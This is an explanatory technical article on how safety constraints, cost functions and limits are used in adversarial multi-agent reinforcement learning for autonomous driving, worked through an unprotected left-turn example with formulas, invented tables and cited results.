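# Safety constraints in adversarial multi-agent reinforcement learning for autonomous driving

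## What adversarial training is and where safety constraints enter

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a control rule by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself so that later actions score higher. Adversarial multi-agent reinforcement learning adds at least one other learning program, called an adversary, to the same simulation and rewards it when the first program fails. Researchers in automated driving turned to this method because crashes are rare. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that ordinary driving data alone cannot properly train or test a driving system because it contains too few dangerous moments. An adversary creates those moments on purpose.

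An adversary rewarded for causing crashes will also cause crashes that no driver could have avoided. A vehicle rewarded for speed and penalized for crashes may still learn to trade an occasional crash for speed. Safety constraints are limits that engineers put on the adversary, the learning process and the finished vehicle to address these problems.

### Learning to turn left

In an unprotected left turn, a vehicle at a junction must cross the oncoming lane through a gap in traffic that no signal holds back. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) models this case in SUMO, a traffic simulator, and its settings provide numerical examples of the basic terms.

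The ego vehicle is the vehicle under training. At each time step it receives an *observation*, which consists of its own speed and heading and the relative distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles. It responds with an *action*, which here is a single acceleration between −7.6 and +7.6 m/s². The simulator then advances all the traffic by one step and returns a *reward*, equal to the ego vehicle's speed divided by the maximum speed of 15 m/s, minus 1 if a collision occurs. An *episode* is one attempt at the turn. It lasts at most 30 steps and succeeds if the vehicle reaches its target lane without a collision.

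The *driving policy* is the function from observation to action. In practice it is a neural network, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the expected return as large as possible:

$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step of the episode, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many episodes, because the traffic differs each time. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. At 0.99, the value Fan and colleagues chose, a reward 30 steps ahead counts for about 74% as much as an immediate one. The policy tries accelerations, some of which end in collisions, and the training procedure shifts $\theta$ towards the choices that led to higher rewards, so nobody writes a rule such as "wait for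 a gap".

The reward discourages crashing but doesn't rule it out. At 12 m/s, a vehicle earns 0.8 for an ordinary step and −0.2 for a step with a collision. By crashing, it therefore loses 1.0, slightly more than it earns in one ordinary step. If the crash ends the episode, it also loses whatever it would have earned afterwards.

Making the penalty for accidents much larger can make a good policy harder to learn, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) explain in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. Suppose that an accident happens with a small probability $p$ and that every accident-free run scores between −1 and 1. The penalty $r$ has to exceed $1/p$ before accidents affect the average enough to change the policy. But the variance of the return grows with $pr^2$, so it exceeds $1/p$ as well. If $p$ is one in a million, both the penalty and the variance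 must be above a million, while everything else the policy does changes the score by only a point or two. A learning procedure that estimates its next adjustment from samples this noisy may need an impractical number of them, or settle on a bad policy. A better network or a faster computer would not remove the difficulty, because it comes from using an average as the objective.

### From one learner to a game

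The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which assumes that the current state of the road and the current action determine the probabilities of the next state. The state is the full situation, and the observation is the part of it that the sensors detect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the assumption fits the vehicle's own motion but not necessarily the behavior of other drivers, pedestrians and cyclists, which also affects the next state. They doubted that game-theoretic extensions of the model would yield practical algorithms, but much of the later work on adversarial driving adopted such an extension.

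That extension is the Markov game, a sequential decision problem in which several agents act and each has its own reward. Some authors call it a stochastic game; *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats the two names as interchangeable and cites Shapley's work of 1953 and Littman's of 1994. With one ego vehicle and one adversary, the game consists of

$$\langle \mathcal{S},\ \mathcal{A},\ \mathcal{A}^{adv},\ P,\ r,\ r^{adv},\ \gamma \rangle$$

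- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the junction.
- $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{A}^{adv}$ are the actions open to the ego vehicle and to the adversary.
- $P(s' \mid s, a, a^{adv})$ is the probability that state $s$ leads to state $s'$ when the ego vehicle takes action $a$ and the adversary takes action $a^{adv}$.
- $r$ and $r^{adv}$ are the two rewards, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor from before.

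The adversary's action depends on the type of adversary. A traffic adversary controls other road users, so at the left turn its action could be the acceleration of the oncoming car. An observation adversary alters what the ego vehicle perceives. Fan and colleagues use an observation adversary that adds a distortion $\delta$ to the true observation $o$, so the ego vehicle receives $o' = o + \delta$. The adversary may change each entry of $o$ by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation bound. Neither player observes the full state in this set-up, so Fan and colleagues add the two players' observations to the list above.

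The game is zero-sum if the adversary's gain always equals the ego vehicle's loss, so that $r^{adv} = -r$, and general-sum if the two rewards are separate. This choice affects which attacks the adversary learns. In either case, as *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains, the best result each agent can reach depends on the policies of all the others. The standard solution concept is therefore the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

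### The max-min objective

For the zero-sum case, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) writes the training problem for driving in a form that, with the adversary's action made explicit, becomes

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\psi \in \Psi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, a_t^{adv})\right]$$

The symbol $\psi$ stands for the adversary's parameters, as $\theta$ does for the ego vehicle's, and $\Psi$ is the set of adversaries that the designer permits, in this case the physically plausible ones. The inner minimum is the lowest return that any permitted adversary can cause for a given driving policy. The outer maximum selects the driving policy for which this lowest return is highest.

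A toy version of the left turn, with invented scores, shows how this differs from ordinary training.

| | Oncoming car holds its speed | Oncoming car accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle turns now | 10 | −20 |
| Ego vehicle waits | 4 | 3 |

If 5% of oncoming drivers accelerate, turning now earns 8.5 on average and waiting earns about 4, so ordinary training favours turning. The max-min objective favours waiting because the worst outcome of waiting is 3, compared with −20 for turning. This makes the vehicle more robust to drivers who accelerate, but it also waits for the 95% who pose no danger.

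If we add a column for an oncoming car that swerves into the ego vehicle no matter what the ego vehicle does, with −20 in both rows, the worst case is the same for both choices and the outer maximum no longer favors either. Mei and colleagues describe this failure in real training. When a collision is unavoidable, the return drops to a large negative number regardless of the action, so the training signal disappears and the policy becomes overly cautious. The contents of $\Psi$ therefore matter as much as the rest of the formula.

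### The alternating loop

Solving the two nested problems exactly is rarely possible, so training approximates the solution by turns. The procedure comes from Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*:

1. Give both players random starting parameters.
2. Keep $\psi$ constant. Run a batch of episodes, update $\theta$ to raise the ego vehicle's return, and repeat for a set number of rounds.
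3. Keep $\theta$ constant. Run new batches and update $\psi$ to raise the adversary's return.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue until the two policies settle.

The loop works with standard learning methods because a player that doesn't change is part of the other player's environment, so each half of the loop is an ordinary single-agent problem.

One pass isn't enough because, as Pinto and colleagues warn, a learner trained against a fixed adversary can overfit to that adversary's particular actions. At the junction, a policy that has only met an oncoming car that speeds up 20 metres before the stop line may learn a response to that behaviour alone. Step 3 then changes the car's behaviour. However, the alternating turns are not guaranteed to converge in general. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* lists instability among the known problems of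 the zero-sum version, along with adversaries that settle on a few unrealistic attacks.

Pinto and colleagues worked with five simulated machines, none of them a car, including a pendulum on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. They were concerned that a policy trained in one simulator often fails where friction or mass is different, and it is infeasible to list every such difference in advance. They borrowed an idea from robust control theory and treated the differences as extra forces on the machine. They then trained a second agent to apply those forces where they did the most damage, for instance at the walker's feet. They called the two agents the protagonist and the adversary and gave them opposite rewards, which makes the game zero-sum.

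The original method already limited the adversary by capping the size of the force it could apply. At zero force, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. Very large forces make learning unstable, and an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the protagonist from doing its task. A cap on force was easy to set for a hopper, but an oncoming driver has no equivalent single limit, because the same burst of acceleration can be harmless at 80 metres and impossible to escape at 10 metres.

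### Two meanings of "multi-agent"

Papers in this field use "multi-agent" for two arrangements. In the first, a single ego vehicle faces one or more adversaries. Fan and colleagues use one ego vehicle and one adversary. In *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi (2019) trained several adversaries together against one vehicle that followed hand-written rules, so only the adversaries learned. The purpose was to find failures during development for engineers to fix.

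In the other arrangement, a team of learning vehicles shares a goal and an attacker disturbs the team. Wang, Wang and Aouf (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles*, study vehicles that cross an intersection, exchange observations and all run the same policy network. Their objective is again a max-min, but the maximum is over the team's policies and the minimum is over distorted versions of the whole team's observations. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, take a similar approach to connected vehicles merging onto a motorway, where another agent learns to inject faults into the vehicles' perceived data.

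The oncoming car at the left turn is the opponent in the single-vehicle arrangement but a partner in the team arrangement, where the attacker is whoever corrupts the data that one or both cars rely on. Wang and colleagues stress that a deceived vehicle endangers the others both by driving erratically and by passing on false information, so a result about a lone vehicle's robustness doesn't carry over to a team. The term "multi-agent" can also be used more loosely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have it in their title only because other people use the road, and their method includes no trained adversary.

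### Where a safety constraint can sit

A designer can constrain the adversary, the policy during training, the commands that reach the vehicle at run time, or any combination of these. Fan and colleagues, for example, limit their adversary's distortions and also constrain the policy as it learns.

**On the adversary.** Mei and colleagues require that every generated scenario $\phi'$ be solvable:

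$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi, \phi') \ge \delta_{\text{safe}}$$

At least one policy in the set of all possible policies $\Pi$ must achieve a return of at least $\delta_{\text{safe}}$, the safety threshold, in that scenario, but the current policy may fail. At the junction, the oncoming car may accelerate late only if prompt braking would still prevent the crash. This kind of constraint keeps scenarios that no policy could survive out of training, but it does not prevent the policy from crashing in scenarios that it could have survived.

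**On the policy during training.** The standard tool is the constrained Markov decision process, which *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Altman. It adds to the ordinary process a cost $c$, a non-negative number that measures harm and stays apart from the reward, and a limit $d$, the most cost allowed:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$$

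The left part is the usual return, and the right part allows only policies whose expected cost stays within the limit. If collisions are penalized inside the reward, a policy can always offset the penalty with enough speed. A separate limit prevents this trade-off because it rules out any policy that exceeds it, however fast that policy drives.

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version for fixed-length episodes that adds up the costs without discounting. If a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, and everything else costs 0, the expected total cost is the probability of a collision. A limit of 0.01 then allows one crash in a hundred left turns. That rate would be unacceptable for a real vehicle, so the safety claim depends heavily on the choice of cost and limit.

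The formula also contains no adversary. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the expected cost with the highest cost that an adversary could cause by altering observations within a set bound, and keeps that cost below the limit. *Robust Constrained Markov Games* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds constraints and uncertainty about the environment into the Markov game. A limit on expected cost stops the policy from trading collisions for speed, but it applies only to an average over the conditions assumed in training. The policy can still make a single fatal turn or fail under an attack that nobody anticipated.

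A safety filter enforces constraints outside the policy at run time, by replacing or correcting unsafe actions before the vehicle carries them out. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes it as an automatic mechanism that continuously monitors the system's state and draws on a fallback policy for safe actions. The filter does not depend on how the policy was produced, which *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) notes is true of run-time methods in general. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reached a related design from their variance argument, in which a learned component decides what the vehicle should try to do and a non-learned planner with hard constraints computes the actual path.

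At the left turn, the policy might command +3 m/s² while an oncoming car closes in, and the filter would brake instead. According to *Physical AI* (2026), the filter needs up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, a corrective action that is still feasible, and a fallback for when its own calculation fails. The first two can be missing at a junction. If an observation adversary has made the oncoming car appear 15 metres further away, a filter that uses the same data will allow the turn. If the ego vehicle is already halfway across the lane, braking stops it in the other car's path. A safety filter catches individual bad commands that training failed to eliminate, but it does not cover cases where its state estimate is wrong or no safe action remains.

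## Turning catastrophic failure into a cost and a limit

Before engineers can constrain an adversary, a policy or a vehicle, they need a cost that measures how bad an outcome is and a limit on how much cost they will accept. The simplest approach sets no limit and subtracts a large penalty from the reward after every crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2016 that a penalty large enough to discourage crashes also makes the return too noisy to learn from. Part of their argument also applies to the alternatives.

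### Why a large crash penalty fails

Suppose the ego vehicle crashes in a fraction $p$ of its left turns and scores $-r$ each time. Every other episode scores between −1, for waiting until time runs out, and +1, for a smooth turn. The expected return is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = -pr + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{no crash}]$$

If the crash probability $p$ is one in a million and the crash penalty $r$ is 1,000, crashes lower the average score by only 0.001. The policy gains 2 points whenever it completes a turn that it would otherwise have abandoned, so five extra turns in every 10,000 offset that loss. Training on the average can therefore favor the policy that crashes. The penalty $r$ has to reach $1/p$, or a million, for the crash term to weigh as much as the rest of the score.

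Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a lower bound on the variance that results:

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \ge pr^2 - (pr + 1 - p)^2$$

The term $pr^2$ is the crashes' contribution to the average squared return, and the bracket is the largest possible size of the average return. With $r$ at one million, the right-hand side is a million minus about 4, so the standard deviation is about 1,000.

An average over $n$ episodes has a standard error of $1000/\sqrt{n}$, so estimating the return to within 0.1 takes about 100 million episodes. Without crashes, 100 episodes would be enough. Training runs use far smaller batches. A batch of 10,000 episodes has a 99% chance of containing no crash, and its update then favors hastier driving. A single crash in such a batch lowers its average return by 100, although crashes lower the true average by only 1.

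The usual remedy for noisy returns is to subtract a baseline, a reference value that does not depend on the action taken. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this only shifts the problem to estimating the baseline, which the program has to do from the same noisy returns. They add that if a crash occurs with probability $p$ in each episode, any method that optimizes the expected return needs about $1/p$ episodes on average to encounter its first crash.

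Using a separate cost and limit removes the need to guess an enormous $r$. A collision can have a cost of 1 however rare it is, because the limit determines how much it matters. But collisions are just as rare as before, so estimating a crash probability of one in a million to within 10% still takes about 100 million episodes. To get more information from each episode, an adversary can make dangerous episodes more common, and a designer can choose a cost that rises before the vehicles touch.

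### What different costs measure

The collision indicator is 1 when a crash occurs and 0 otherwise. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of it in the MetaDrive simulator, assigning a cost of 1 to each collision or lane departure. Impact speed, the relative speed at contact, can be added to account for a crash's severity. Time to collision is the gap to another vehicle divided by the closing speed, so a 30-metre gap closing at 15 m/s gives 2 seconds. The paper uses time to collision, along with speed limits and heading error, to mark states as unsafe before a failure occurs.

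The fourth candidate is a breach of a minimum safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define such a distance as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that turns the legal duty of care into mathematics. For a rear car at speed $v_r$ behind a front car at speed $v_f$, it is

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r \rho + \tfrac{1}{2} a_{\text{max,accel}}\, \rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2 a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

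The formula covers the worst case within stated bounds. The front car brakes at up to $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The rear car takes time $\rho$ to react, may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ during that time, and then brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the front car's stopping distance. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

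In an illustrative case, both cars travel at 15 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², rear braking of at least 4 m/s² and front braking of at most 8 m/s². The minimum distance is then 7.5 + 0.4 + 34.0 − 14.1 = 27.8 metres. A response time of one second would raise it to 42.9 metres.

Four invented events on a single lane show where the costs differ.

| Event | Collision indicator | Impact speed (m/s) | Time to collision under 2 s | Ego vehicle breaches RSS distance |
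|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego touches a stopped car at 2 m/s | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Ego hits a stopped car at 15 m/s | 1 | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Ego follows 12 m behind a car, both at 15 m/s | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Another car hits the stationary ego from behind at 10 m/s | 1 | 10 | Yes, if it covers traffic behind | No |

The collision indicator gives a scrape and a serious crash the same value. Impact speed separates them, but it stays at zero until contact, so it is nonzero as rarely as the indicator. It also doesn't account for how vulnerable the other party is, and a 10 m/s impact is far more dangerous to a pedestrian than to the driver of another car. Time to collision doesn't detect the tailgating in the third row because the gap isn't closing. RSS detects it, with a shortfall of 15.8 metres, but assigns no breach to a driver who is hit by someone else, because it is designed to define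 responsibility for a crash rather than measure injury.

Under RSS, a rear car that starts at a safe distance and brakes as prescribed when the gap becomes too short will not hit the front car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this by induction over successive dangerous moments, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the proof for the lengthwise direction in KeYmaera X, a program that checks such proofs mechanically. However, the guarantee holds only while the front car brakes no harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. A higher value makes this assumption more likely to hold but requires more cautious driving. With no upper bound, the rear car has to treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still, and the distance in the example grows to 41.9 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. A left turn also crosses a lane, so a lengthwise distance covers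 only part of its danger.

Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, derive the cost from the predicted movements of surrounding cars. They object to any fixed rule from state to cost because it would assign the same cost to two oncoming cars with the same position and speed, even if one is about to turn off and the other, more dangerous one will drive straight on. Using predictions makes the cost more responsive, but the measure of harm then depends on a prediction that may be wrong.

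A designer can also combine a cost for getting too close with a cost for colliding. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) assigns a cost when a robot comes within a danger distance of an obstacle and ends the episode at a shorter collision distance. The learner therefore gets a signal well before contact, but the collision needs a large cost of its own. If each step in the danger zone costs 1, and a crash also costs 1 and ends the episode, then crashing immediately costs less than spending ten steps in the zone without contact.

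### Limits on the average, on every state and on the tail

The next choice is how to limit the cost. Let $C$ be the total cost of an episode, without discounting. The main options are

- a limit on expected cost, $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$
- a limit at every state, $\mathbb{P}[c(s_t, a_t) \le \xi] = 1$ for every step $t$
- a limit on the tail, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the first two among seven common forms. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst episodes. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to limit cost, and in full it is

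$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 F_C^{-1}(u)\, du$$

Here $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes does not exceed, so at $\alpha = 0.95$ the formula gives the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. Some papers use $\alpha$ for the size of the tail, so $\alpha = 0.05$ in one paper can describe the same limit as $\alpha = 0.95$ in another.

The following two invented policies have the same expected cost when cost is impact speed in m/s.

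| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 turns | 10 at 1.5 m/s | 1 at 15 m/s |
| Expected cost | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Average of worst 1% of turns | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average of worst 0.1% of turns | 1.5 | 15 |
| Highest cost in any turn | 1.5 | 15 |

If policy A scrapes a bumper in 1% of turns, and policy B has a crash that may kill somebody in 0.1% of turns at ten times the cost, a limit on expected cost can't distinguish between them. Counting only collisions would even make B look safer. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction of turns, distinguishes between them only if that fraction is small enough. At 1%, it includes nine harmless turns for each of B's crashes, so B's average equals A's. The fraction therefore has to be about as small as the probability of the catastrophe, and estimating CVaR at that level again requires a huge number of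 episodes.

Tail limits such as those on conditional value at risk (CVaR) are useful only when the cost reflects how severe a crash is. If the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, limiting CVaR is equivalent to limiting the crash probability $p$, because CVaR over the worst $1-\alpha$ fraction of episodes equals $p/(1-\alpha)$ whenever $p < 1-\alpha$. For example, a CVaR limit of 0.1 on the worst 5% of episodes limits the crash probability to 0.005.

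*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a related limit, on the probability that the total cost exceeds a set level. If at most one turn in 500 may involve an impact above 2 m/s, Policy B passes, and it would still pass if its one crash happened at 30 m/s. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses CVaR instead because it accounts for the severity of losses beyond the threshold.

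Limits at every state come closest to what people expect of a car, and *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) calls them essential for driving. But a rule of "no collision in any state" is impossible to satisfy in traffic, because a car hemmed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbors from hitting it. Even a rule of "never closer than the RSS distance" fails when another driver cuts in. RSS avoids this problem by constraining the ego vehicle's response, requiring it to brake once the gap is too short, even if another driver caused it.

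Hu and colleagues tested the effect of adding a state limit by giving the policy both an expected-cost limit and a learned check on whether the next five steps stay out of unsafe states. The table shows their average results on 20 road maps not used in training.

| Method | Reached destination | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard learning method with no limit | 71% | 15.25 |
| PPO with an expected-cost limit | 63% | 2.56 |
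| Expected-cost limit and five-step check | 91% | 1.31 |

The combination did best on both measures, but its cost of 1.31 means more than one collision or lane departure per trip, on roads that the simulator had filled with accidents. The five-step check enters training as a weighted penalty, so the trained policy doesn't have the guarantee that the formula describes.

An expected-cost limit can still bound the chance of any failure, if the cost counts unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues use the inequality

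$$\mathbb{P}[\text{at least one unsafe step}] \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps per episode below 0.01 therefore keeps the probability of an episode containing any below 0.01. The bound can be very loose. If 1% of episodes each contain ten unsafe steps and the rest contain none, the expected number is 0.1, although the probability is only 0.01. Experimenters also have only a finite number of runs from which to estimate an expected cost, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

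### From a limit to the road

The earlier limit of one crash in 100 left turns can be compared with the crash rate on US roads. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), citing US federal data, gives about 6.7 million police-reported crashes a year over 3.2 trillion vehicle miles, or 2.1 crashes per million miles.

Comparing the two requires a number of turns per mile. This comparison assumes that drivers make one unprotected left turn per mile and that every human crash happens during such a turn. The second assumption is unrealistic, but it favors the learned policy. Human drivers then crash 2.1 times per million turns, and the policy may crash 10,000 times, about 4,800 times as often. If drivers make such a turn only once in ten miles, the ratio is still almost 500.

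Several other assumptions affect the result, but none comes close to closing the gap. Police reports omit many minor bumps that a simulator would count. The total counts a two-car crash once although it involves two drivers, so a driver's risk of being in a crash is up to about twice the stated rate. The result also depends on how a crash is defined. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues found in 2024 that, over 7.1 million miles, driverless Waymo cars had a police-reported crash rate 55% below the human benchmark and an injury crash rate 80% below it.

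The most important assumption is that training traffic resembles real traffic, but adversarial traffic is hostile by design. If such an attack occurred in one of every 10,000 real turns and the policy never crashed otherwise, a crash rate of 0.01 under attack would mean one crash per million turns on the road, below the human figure above. The same limit could therefore be unacceptable or quite good, depending on how often the attack occurs in real traffic, which the simulator cannot measure.

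Fatal crashes need a separate measure. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts the human rate since 2014 at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or one for every 150 to 190 police-reported crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017) use a human rate of one fatal accident per million hours of driving, which at their assumed speed of 30 mph is 3.3 per 100 million miles, more than twice the newer figure. They propose a target of one fatality per billion hours, a thousandth of their human rate.

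### How costs and limits go wrong

Cost and arrival rate each mean little without the other. A vehicle that stays at the stop line causes no collision, has no impact speed and keeps every RSS distance to the cars ahead, so never moving may be the easiest safe policy to find under a strict limit. In results from Hu and colleagues, TRPO-Lag, which limits only expected cost, had one of the lowest costs at 1.57 per episode but reached its destination only 27% of the time. They attribute this to reduced exploration and the difficulty of balancing the two objectives. A high arrival rate can also come with unsafe driving. In their sharp left turn, unconstrained PPO arrived in all 50 trials with an average cost of 3.70, so a "successful" trip could include several collisions or lane departures.

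Training usually discounts later costs in the same way as later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash with a cost of 1 counts as 0.75 if it happens at the last step of a 30-step left turn, which is tolerable. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe merging episodes of about 250 steps, at ten steps per second. A crash at the end of one counts as only 0.08, so a discounted cost limit of 0.01 would permit such crashes in up to 12% of episodes.

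Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, who worked with a humanoid robot and a drone, calculated how much to tighten the limit. They count the discounted unsafe steps and scale the limit by the same discounting. If the intended failure probability is $\delta$ and an episode has $T+1$ steps, the discounted constraint guarantees only that the probability stays below $\delta\,\kappa(\gamma)$, where

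$$\kappa(\gamma) = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, $\kappa$ is about 1.16 for 30 steps and 4.5 for 250, so a limit intended to guarantee 1% guarantees only 4.5% in the longer episode. Dividing the limit by $\kappa$ restores the intended guarantee but makes the policy more conservative. Removing the discount would also work, but Mestres and colleagues found that training went better with the discount. The robot-navigation method with the danger distance instead limits the undiscounted total and uses discounting only inside the network that predicts future cost.

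An engineer can choose the limit by tuning, trying values such as 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 and keeping whichever gives a good balance of speed and crashes. A limit chosen this way reflects how the algorithm performed on that simulator and isn't based on an acceptable level of risk. Published work often makes it hard to tell how the limit was chosen. For example, the table of settings in Hu and colleagues' paper includes the discount factor and the initial weights on both constraints but not the cost limit.

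A limit can be derived from a risk target for real driving. Suppose the goal is to match human drivers, and assume that they make one unprotected left turn per mile and that a tenth of all police-reported crashes happen at such turns. Real traffic data would have to replace both assumptions. The limit is then about 0.2 crashes per million turns, so a policy that just meets it crashes once in roughly five million ordinary episodes. Training batches of a few thousand episodes are too small to check that limit directly. A team that trains with a looser limit in hostile traffic therefore has to state how often it expects such traffic on the road, because otherwise the limit can't be related to a real crash rate.

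## Choosing the adversary and what it is rewarded for

In adversarial training, a policy learns to avoid only the failures that the adversary produces. The designer decides what the adversary controls, how far ahead it plans, whether it keeps learning as the driving policy improves, and which outcomes it is rewarded for. Recent papers differ most in the reward. One approach gives the adversary the negative of the ego vehicle's return, while another rewards it only for collisions.

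### Control, foresight and continued learning

A traffic adversary, which drives other vehicles, must stay within their physical limits and any further limit on how unusual their behavior may be. An observation adversary, which distorts the ego vehicle's input, must stay within the perturbation bound ε. Fan and colleagues test ε values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. A third type of adversary alters the messages that connected vehicles send each other and mainly threatens teams of vehicles.

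The ego vehicle can learn different things from hostile traffic than from an adversary that distorts its observations. At the left turn, it can detect an oncoming car accelerating, so the policy can learn to recognize the danger and brake. If an observation adversary makes the same car look slower than it is, the policy can't detect the danger and can only learn to react less to small changes in its input or to leave larger gaps. Good results against hostile traffic are therefore weak evidence that a policy can handle distorted perception.

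Adversaries also differ in how far ahead they plan. Many observation adversaries pick the distortion that does the most damage at the next step. Fan and colleagues train theirs by reinforcement learning on the discounted sum of future rewards, so it can make a small change now that leads to a crash later. In one test episode that they trace step by step, four of the five policies collided around steps 15 to 20, after several steps of distorted input had each shifted the vehicle's actions. One episode can illustrate this mechanism but can't show how often it matters.

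ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, picks a complete trajectory for the hostile car before the scene starts. The car follows that trajectory whatever the ego vehicle does, so an ego vehicle that brakes early may escape an attack that a reactive adversary would have adjusted.

The same paper tests whether the attacker should keep learning as the driver improves, using driving policies trained with TD3, a standard algorithm. Policies trained on recorded traffic alone crashed in 34.4% of test scenes. Training against an attacker that was tuned once against the initial driver and then frozen raised the crash rate to 37.8%, although the policies completed more of their routes. With an attacker that kept updating, the crash rate was 25.5%. A frozen attacker keeps exploiting the initial driver's weaknesses even after the driver has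 changed.

### From finding failures to training on them

In 2019, Wachi's FailMaker-AdvRL used several adversarial cars to make a rule-based car fail. With several attackers, it is hard to tell which deserve the reward. Suppose one blocks the rule-based car's lane, a second brakes in front of it, and a third is driving normally 200 metres away when the crash happens. Giving all three the same reward reinforces the third car's irrelevant driving, and this noise also slows the other two cars' learning. Wachi's method identifies the cars that contributed to the failure and shares the reward among them. He demonstrated it in a simple environment and in a driving simulator.

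In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) attacked learned policies and then retrained them. Their scenario was a T-junction in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, where two ego vehicles drove straight across while an adversarial car turned left. Each car saw only its own camera images, and the adversary had no access to the other cars' inputs or network weights.

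In the experiment, the two ego vehicles first trained for 610 episodes without an adversary. The adversary then trained for 101 episodes against one of them, whose policy stayed fixed. Finally, the ego vehicles retrained for 306 episodes against the trained adversary. The adversary did not train again, so the experiment completed only one round of the alternating loop that Pinto and colleagues proposed.

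Sharif and Marijan compared two reward functions for the adversary. Both rewarded progress, speed and, to a small degree, driving off the road. One also gave a much larger bonus for collisions. Neither was the negative of the ego vehicles' reward, so both games were general-sum. The table gives the average rate of collisions with other cars over 50 test episodes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test condition | First ego vehicle | Second ego vehicle |
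|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0 | 0 |
| Collision-rewarded adversary, before retraining | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Collision-rewarded adversary, after retraining | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Off-road-rewarded adversary, before retraining | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Off-road-rewarded adversary, after retraining | 0.08 | 0.07 |

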